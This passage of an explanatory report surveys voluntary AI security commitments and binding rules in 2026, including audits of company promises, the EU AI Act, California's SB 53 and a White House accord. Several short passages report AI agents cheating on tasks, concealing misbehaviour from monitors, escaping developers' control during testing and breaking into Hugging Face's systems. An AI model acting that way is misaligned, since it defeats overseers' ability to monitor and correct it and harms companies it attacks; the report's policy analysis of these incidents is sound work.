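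All 12 policies provide for their own revision, but only eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The least common element, testing with good tools and enough attempts, is also one of the most important for a gate. Without it, a laboratory may underestimate a model's capabilities and wrongly place it below a threshold.

The table records whether a policy mentions an element, but the wording varies a lot. Meta's policy says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The table counts both as having capability thresholds. How much a company has promised depends on the verb, as with "shall" and "should" in EN 304 223.

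METR knows these policies well, partly because it proposed the idea in 2023, but that also means it isn't a neutral observer of whether the idea has worked. Its comparison also covers only one point in time, and OpenAI's entry refers to a framework that the company was rewriting eight months later.

### Checking 16 companies against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched for evidence that companies had kept their promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

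The commitments are broad, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched each company's websites, reports and policies for evidence published by 31 December 2024, using a language-model search service to help find documents. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications contained enough evidence, and 0 if they didn't or if the search found nothing. News reports and leaks didn't count.

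| Commitment | Indicators | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk on the list |
| Sharing information | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum for it; two showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | Average of 17%; 11 companies at zero |
| Reports of flaws from outsiders | 2 | Average of 34.4%; eight companies at zero |
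| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | Average of 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |

OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was just above half, but the reported figures differ. The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the journal's web page and the preprint give 52%. The 16 scores listed in the published paper average 52.5%.

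The published paper also has two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The second can't be right. The paper reports that 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places with an average of 74%. The other ten companies averaged about 40%. Members may take the commitments more seriously, or they may be large companies that publish more in general.

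### How far to trust the scores

Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. If they had guessed at random, they would have agreed about half the time, because about half of all the scores were positive. Wang and colleagues still call the agreement substantial. They blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a promise to protect children. The researchers settled the 117 disagreements by discussion and published their reason for every score, so companies can challenge particular scores.

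Half of the companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, even though they made no models that produce either. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall average would fall from 52.5% to about 49%. On weight security, by contrast, companies that mostly use other firms' models could score zero for not describing how they protect their own. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify which kinds of company they apply to.

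The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with an excellent programme for detecting disloyal employees would score 0 if it never mentioned the programme. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had promised to act but not to publish evidence of it. Scores can also overstate what a company does. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

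The audit also can't show that the promises changed anything. A company that had tested its models with red teams since 2021 would get the same credit as one that started because of its White House promise. To tell such cases apart, the researchers suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about it.

Other assessments have similar limits. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies about their progress after a year, six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found more evidence of red teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or accepting outside reports of flaws. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard, has 100 indicators covering a model's data, computing power and effects as well as its risks. It also depends heavily on what developers disclose.

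### When secrecy is reasonable

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, so a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. A map of the network or a list of the people with access would help an attacker. Some information may also belong to a government or another company.

The risk of helping thieves is a weaker excuse for not disclosing security measures than it seems. Each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company through its public documents. Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access. Statements this general are of very little use to a thief, and the 11 companies that scored zero could probably have published something similar.

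Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero in the audit, but METR's comparison a year later lists weight security in each of their policies. Part of the change may be progress, but part probably comes from different standards, since METR counted commitments in a policy while the audit looked for evidence of particular practices.

Companies can also show confidential evidence to outsiders who publish only their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*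 (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The value of the assessors' conclusions will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

### Promises to accept reports of flaws

Security is a poor reason for companies to stay silent about vulnerability reporting, because a reward for finding flaws works only if researchers know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The two indicators were whether a company had set up rewards or contests and whether its existing reward scheme covered AI systems. If the average of 34.4% is right, three companies met both indicators and five met one.

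A researcher who probes a model without permission may also worry about legal action. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and others, which found that companies' rules on AI flaws were unclear and uneven and discouraged outside research. A company that offers a reward scheme therefore needs to define what researchers may test and promise not to sue those who stay within the limits.

The audit checked whether such schemes existed, not whether companies answered the reports, so a company that ignored a warning, as Cline did, could still score full marks on both indicators. A better measure would be how long companies take to reply to a report and to fix the flaw. The shop could start tracking both times with just a contact address and a dated list.

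## Binding rules, and how voluntary practice counts under them

When seven companies made their promises to the White House in July 2023, hardly any binding law dealt specifically with AI models. By December 2026, developers of the most capable models have legal duties in the EU and California, and China requires many public AI services to register before launch. The EU has postponed its AI law's security requirements for high-risk systems, but other parts of the law already apply. Courts and regulators can also take voluntary codes into account, sometimes in ways that the firms adopting them didn't expect.

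### The rules in December 2026

The EU dates in the table reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties for engineers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Documentation; for the most capable models, also evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
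| EU AI Act: transparency | Firms that offer chatbots or content generators | Telling people they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | Applies since 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: ban on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material | Providers and users of AI systems | Adequate safeguards, even in tools built for something else | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
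| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | Mainly providers | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), among others | **Postponed** to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Mainly providers | The same | **Postponed** to 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Reporting exploited flaws; later, secure design and updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
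| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publishing and following a safety framework; reporting critical incidents | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | A framework similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 |
| China's measures on generative AI | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch | Applies since 15 August 2023 |

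The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none has passed.

### What the EU postponed

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and to stay that way throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the system must also resist poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

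Firms got 16 more months to comply for the first group of high-risk systems and another year for AI in regulated products. According to the Omnibus, this was because the technical standards that would help firms comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The AI Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly one that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A team that releases new versions every day could make such a change without noticing, so it should keep a complete record of the version that was live on the starting date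 and have somebody compare major changes with it. Replacing the underlying model could well count, which is a problem for a firm whose supplier might replace the model without changing its name.

### What applies to the refund shop

The shop's refund assistant isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 will not bind it even in 2028. The shop must still tell customers that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty so that it requires no particular level of knowledge. Generated text needs machine-readable marks, and a shop that relies on its model supplier to add them should get that commitment in writing. Data protection law already requires appropriate security for customers' messages and orders.

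The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover an assistant that exists only on the shop's website. If the shop puts it in an app that customers download, the app may count as a product, and the Act can then cover the remote services the app needs. The maker of such a product has to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it.

The shop could come under a stricter rule if it sells clothes and adds a tool that creates images of customers wearing them. Since 2 December, the EU has banned image tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce nude images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban applies even if nobody designed the tool for that purpose. The Omnibus lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.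 Safeguards are adequate under the Omnibus if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

This tool legally needs guardrails before it can be sold, and the shop could use its test reports as evidence that it complies. The EU has set no maximum failure rate, so the shop would have to show what comparable tools achieve and keep up with them as they improve.

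### How a standard can give a presumption of conformity

Voluntary practice has its clearest legal effect in the EU through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard, then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a high-risk system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the firm, but has to show where the system fails to meet those requirements. A firm that doesn't follow the standard can comply in another way, but has to show that its system meets the requirements.

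The first example for the AI Act is EN 18286, a quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It does not give a presumption of conformity with the security duties in Article 15.

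BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard to which some firms are already certified. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. BSI sells certification, so it gains when firms decide they need another standard, but anyone can check these two gaps against the text.

The cybersecurity standard is still a draft. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised European standards bodies, for the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026. In May 2026 they released the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, for comment, and the German consultation ran until 15 July. DIN's catalogue entry in Germany,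 *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the draft from 149.80 euros, while ETSI's standard is free.

The quality management standard went out for comment at the end of October 2025 and gained legal effect just under a year later. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready around April 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. Given the missed deadlines, a team probably shouldn't count on the standard being ready by then.

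EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it for this purpose. CEN and CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) does not give it legal effect either, because the draft does not require firms to follow any other document.

The draft covers only attacks specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. It would not cover a stolen publishing token like the one used against Cline, whereas EN 304 223 requires developers to secure their pipelines. The draft is more detailed on AI-specific attacks. For each of the five problems in Article 15, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving an attack, and on controlling the damage. It also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good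 enough.

Under one of the draft's general principles, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A firm that rents its model may depend on this principle. If it has no access to the weights, it can't scan them for a backdoor, but it could explain how it limits what the model can do.

The Omnibus also confirms another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential security requirements, the law treats it as meeting the Article 15 requirements too, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. Accuracy and robustness still need separate work. Standards for this route are only beginning to arrive, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*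 dates the first to 18 November 2026.

It matters who writes these documents because they can determine who has to prove what. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The code for general-purpose models

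The law treats developers of general-purpose models differently. They all must document their models, with exemptions for some open-source ones, and give firms that build on a model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits. The shop's supplier has this duty, so the shop can ask for the information even if its contract doesn't mention it. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also test those models against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models.

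A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both companies remained subject to the underlying duties.

The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the Omnibus gives such codes "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the law doesn't presume that it does. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so the code was the best option available.

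Signing also creates fairly specific work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. A signatory has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also has to describe the assignments in its safety framework and give the people assigned enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could determine whether a laboratory's pre-release testing team gets the processors it needs when the product team wants them too.

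Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### China's filing requirement and its pass marks

In China, a licensing step gives a voluntary standard practical force. The country's 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The 2024 technical document TC260-003 explains how to carry out the assessment, and China turned it into a recommended national standard in 2025. Recommended standards are formally optional, but a firm that needs to complete the filing has a strong reason to follow this one.

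Unlike ETSI's standard, TC260-003 sets numerical thresholds. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When at least 1,000 of them are sampled at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

Meeting these pass marks still depends partly on chance, since a model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass a 1,000-question test about half the time. The unacceptable answers also include political content that the Chinese state forbids, so the figures measure something different from resistance to attack.

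### California makes a company's own policy enforceable

SB 53 leaves most of the technical choices to the developer. The 2025 law requires large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

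This changes the legal status of policies like those METR compared. If a company's SB 53 framework includes a firm promise to stop development, the state can enforce it. Companies therefore have an incentive to word their frameworks cautiously unless officials insist on detail.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies verify the claims. The reasoning is that companies hold much of the expertise, and that lawmakers need better evidence before they write stricter rules. According to the report, how well this works will depend on choices such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Several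 contributors, who know the subject well, have since changed jobs, and some now have a stake in the outcome. One moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state office that receives the incident reports.

The law normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. But it counts losing control of a model as critical only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July, would have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

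New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. None of these laws applies to the refund shop, because it doesn't train frontier models, but the shop can read what its supplier publishes under them.

### Safe harbours, purchasing and contracts

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named practice. Under an early example, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a business sued for negligence after a data breach has a defence if its written security programme reasonably conformed to one of several recognised frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 series. Ohio's list doesn't include EN 304 223. The defence covers only data breaches, so it wouldn't help a firm sued over a wrongly refused refund.

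Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a similar provision. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for instance through red teaming. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies if the firm substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. EN 304 223 could arguably count as such a framework, but it could also be seen as a list of security requirements, so a firm that wanted certainty would use NIST's profile. The defence has limited value because the law mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

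Purchasing rules will affect most suppliers sooner. Since 2014, the UK government has required Cyber Essentials for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. The certificate remains voluntary in law, but a company without it cannot win those contracts. A public body could likewise require conformity with EN 304 223 in its tenders, and a supplier that signed such a contract and then skipped the security tests would be in breach.

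EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The Omnibus made failure to do so punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so a team that downloads a small, specialised open-source model may have to investigate it without the supplier's help.

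Another exception could affect a firm that adapts another company's finished product. If the firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the firm becomes the provider. The original company must then normally give it documentation and disclose known weaknesses, unless the company clearly specified that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes. Engineers should therefore read the terms before building on the product.

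### What a careful firm would have done

A customer who loses money can sometimes sue even if no law specifically covers AI. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care, and a published code of practice can help show what reasonable care involves.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a case much like the shop's. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, although another page of its website said the opposite. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a firm in Air Canada's position would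 want evidence like the shop's record of which policy page the assistant retrieved and when somebody last checked that page.

Following common practice does not always protect a firm from liability for negligence. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Dai and colleagues found that few public agent projects include tests for prompt injection. A firm that skipped such tests could cite that finding to show it followed common practice, but an injured customer could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that the practice itself was inadequate. EN 304 223 might help the customer more than the firm, since it shows that a recognised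 body had called for security testing.

A firm that conformed to EN 304 223 would have good evidence of care, but a court could still ask whether the firm should have done more about a risk it knew of.

### When a safety claim becomes deceptive

A firm that advertises a practice and doesn't follow it may break consumer law, even if no law requires the practice. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised stronger encryption than it provided. Zoom settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to regular outside assessments of its security. Similarly, a shop that advertises that it "tests every release to EN 304 223" but skips the tests on some releases has made a false claim, even though the standard is voluntary.

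On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He claims that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated on tasks, concealed misbehaviour from monitors and attacked other companies (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

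No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company also said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The disclosure claim bears most directly on voluntary practice. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, the court may have to decide whether a company with a policy of disclosing breaches where possible can leave out two-thirds of such incidents. The two counts might use different definitions of an incident.

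The state is asking for court orders, repayment, any profits from the alleged practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of about 53 undisclosed incidents, the penalties would total $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than either sum, because they could turn some of OpenAI's voluntary safeguards into legal obligations.

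Florida has also sued OpenAI, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That case is also undecided.

At the federal level, the FTC has subpoenaed documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026 in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are demands for information, and the agency may never bring a case.

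A firm can avoid much of the risk under deception law by promising little, which weakens it as a source of security rules. SB 53 deals with this for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a framework. The refund shop has no such duty, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to delete the page about its tests. The shop would do better to keep the page and describe only what the pipeline records, such as the date and result of the last test.

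### From EN 304 223 to the EU AI Act

Suppose the shop builds a second tool, which ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a tool launched after 2 December 2027 will have to meet the full set of duties. A team that already follows EN 304 223 has useful records but still has a good deal to add.

| Subject | What EN 304 223 already provides | What the team still has to add |
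|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the firm's roles | A written decision on whether the system is high-risk and whether the firm is its provider |
| Risks | A threat model | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that involve no attacker |
| Data | Sources and integrity checks | Checks that the data are relevant, representative and examined for bias |
| Performance | Security tests before release | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use; tests of robustness and of each relevant AI-specific attack |
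| Human control | Technical measures to support oversight | A way for trained staff to understand, overrule and stop the system |
| Logs | Records of system and user actions | Keeping them for at least six months |
| Suppliers | Due diligence | A written agreement on information, access and help |
| Management | Individual security processes | A quality management system, for which EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity |
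| After launch | Monitoring and an incident plan | A monitoring plan for the whole system; reports of serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days |
| Approval | Nothing equivalent | A conformity assessment, a signed declaration, a CE mark and registration in an EU database |

For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the shop wouldn't need an outside inspector. Small firms may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality system to their size. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with an optional template, by 2 September 2027, which would leave three months to adapt to it.

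Bias is likely to take the most new work, because EN 304 223 is about security. The team might find that its tool ranks applicants with foreign names lower, even though nobody has tampered with it. Testing for this can require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that a firm normally may not process. The amended Act allows the firm to use such data when other data is not enough, provided it restricts access, doesn't pass the data on, and deletes it once the bias is corrected.

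Before the cybersecurity standard is finished, the team can start negotiating the supplier agreement, extending the threat model to harms that don't involve an attacker, and adding accuracy and bias tests to the release gate. It should store the test results with each build, because the provider will later have to include them in technical documentation that an authority may ask to see.

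## Can voluntary practice stand in for binding rules?

The shop could finish this work on its hiring tool early while a competitor sells a similar tool without security tests until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. A binding rule can apply to that competitor without its agreement, set the same minimum for every firm, and provide for compliance checks, penalties for firms that fall short, and remedies for injured people. Voluntary practice can do some of this, but mostly where someone else, such as a large customer, an insurer or a business partner, has power over the firm.

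### Two sets of promises from 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

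- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

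The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The commitment on boards is weaker, as companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and meet its deadline before any audit has started.

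A day later, on 4 December, Britain's Ditchley Foundation published the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III convened in September. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the companies involved as signatories. But the foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says only that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations contributed, so it is unclear whether any company has promised anything specific.

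### What a binding rule does, and who else could do it

The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Ordinary firms face pressure to adopt a code mostly from business customers, few of whom require their suppliers to hold any security certificate. Consumers exert even less pressure, because hardly anyone chooses a shop based on how secure its chatbot is.

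Companies that rent out models could reach far more firms by refusing to serve products that had not passed a security test. The refund shop would then have to test its assistant. A supplier that did this alone would lose customers to rivals and to models that anyone can download. Governments also have buying power. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, recommended making good practice on frontier models a condition of government contracts for AI and cloud companies. It also wanted Congress to create a regulator that could enforce minimum standards, which would cover companies that don't sell to the government.

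EN 304 223 has no pass marks, which makes a common minimum hard to achieve. The accord's "minimum internal standards" could also vary between companies if each writes its own. This may improve, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

The accord relies on outside auditors for verification but doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An audit firm might, for example, assess controls it had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, auditors who do the work properly get undercut by those who don't. Both commentators work for companies that sell audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements.

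There is good experimental evidence for their concern from another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in an experiment published in 2013, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The accord's signatories will choose and pay their own auditors. (The Gujarat factories also had a regulator and a legal limit, so the experiment shows how to make audits honest, and not that audits work without law.)

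Audits of AI products also go out of date quickly. Desai praises a new service that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. At five changes each working day, the refund shop would make about 325 changes between tests. Its own release gate would have to cover those changes, and the auditor could check that the gate had run each time.

Governments can test AI models without requiring developers to take part. An executive order from June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that taking part is optional. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch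 a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the testing framework. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure.

Customers, insurers and trade associations can punish a company without a law, but only unevenly. Customers can cancel contracts, and insurers can charge a firm without tests more or refuse to cover it. Insurers need years of claims data to set sensible prices, though, and they mostly lack it for AI. Some would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trade associations can expel or embarrass members,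 but competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses the accord's deadlines.

Remedies for injured people are the hardest part of binding rules to replace with voluntary practice. The shop can promise to compensate any customer its assistant misleads, and its model supplier can promise to compensate the shop, but neither promise covers outsiders. If someone else's AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may have no contract with the agent's developer and would then have to go to court.

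### Who pays for security and who gets hurt

Suppose privacy checks would cost the shop 20,000 euros a year and prevent 40,000 euros of harm. Without the checks, the shop would bear 10,000 euros of that harm, and customers whose addresses leaked would bear the other 30,000. The checks are worth twice what they cost, but the shop would lose 10,000 euros a year by running them. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

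Making the shop pay for its customers' losses would change its decision if enough of them claimed compensation. They would have to recover at least a third of the 30,000 euros for the checks to pay for themselves. Many people whose address leaks never find out which company leaked it, so the share they recover could easily be lower. Competition also discourages the checks, because a rival that skips them saves 20,000 euros and can cut its prices.

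Firms in an industry have a reason to cooperate on improvements, because one company's disaster can damage the reputation of them all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three ways this cooperation can fail. Firms may free-ride, leaving the effort to others while sharing the better reputation. Under adverse selection, the worst performers join a scheme because they most need its good name. Under moral hazard, members relax once they have joined, since outsiders can't see their effort. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The White House accord also followed a run of embarrassing incidents.

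Supporters of voluntary codes can reply, with good reason, that codes can appear quickly. The accord came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act entered into force. Companies also know things that officials don't. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose members did best in the audit of the 2023 promises, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that it has set up a channel for sharing information about threats and allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. It began this work before models had their present hacking abilities. It is harder to establish how much safer the work has made anyone than how much it cost.

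A voluntary code is also easier to correct than a law. In 2024, a legislature might reasonably have required every AI product to block a fixed list of prompt injections. Ma and colleagues' results with adaptive attackers now make that look like a poor test, but firms would still be paying to pass it until lawmakers amended the law.

But a company can weaken its own rules as easily as it can improve them. A law also doesn't have to contain the technical detail that goes out of date. The EU leaves much of that detail to standards bodies, and California leaves it to developers, who set it out in frameworks they publish. The argument that laws are too slow to update is therefore stronger against detailed legislation than against legislation in general.

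### The chemical industry's experiment with self-regulation

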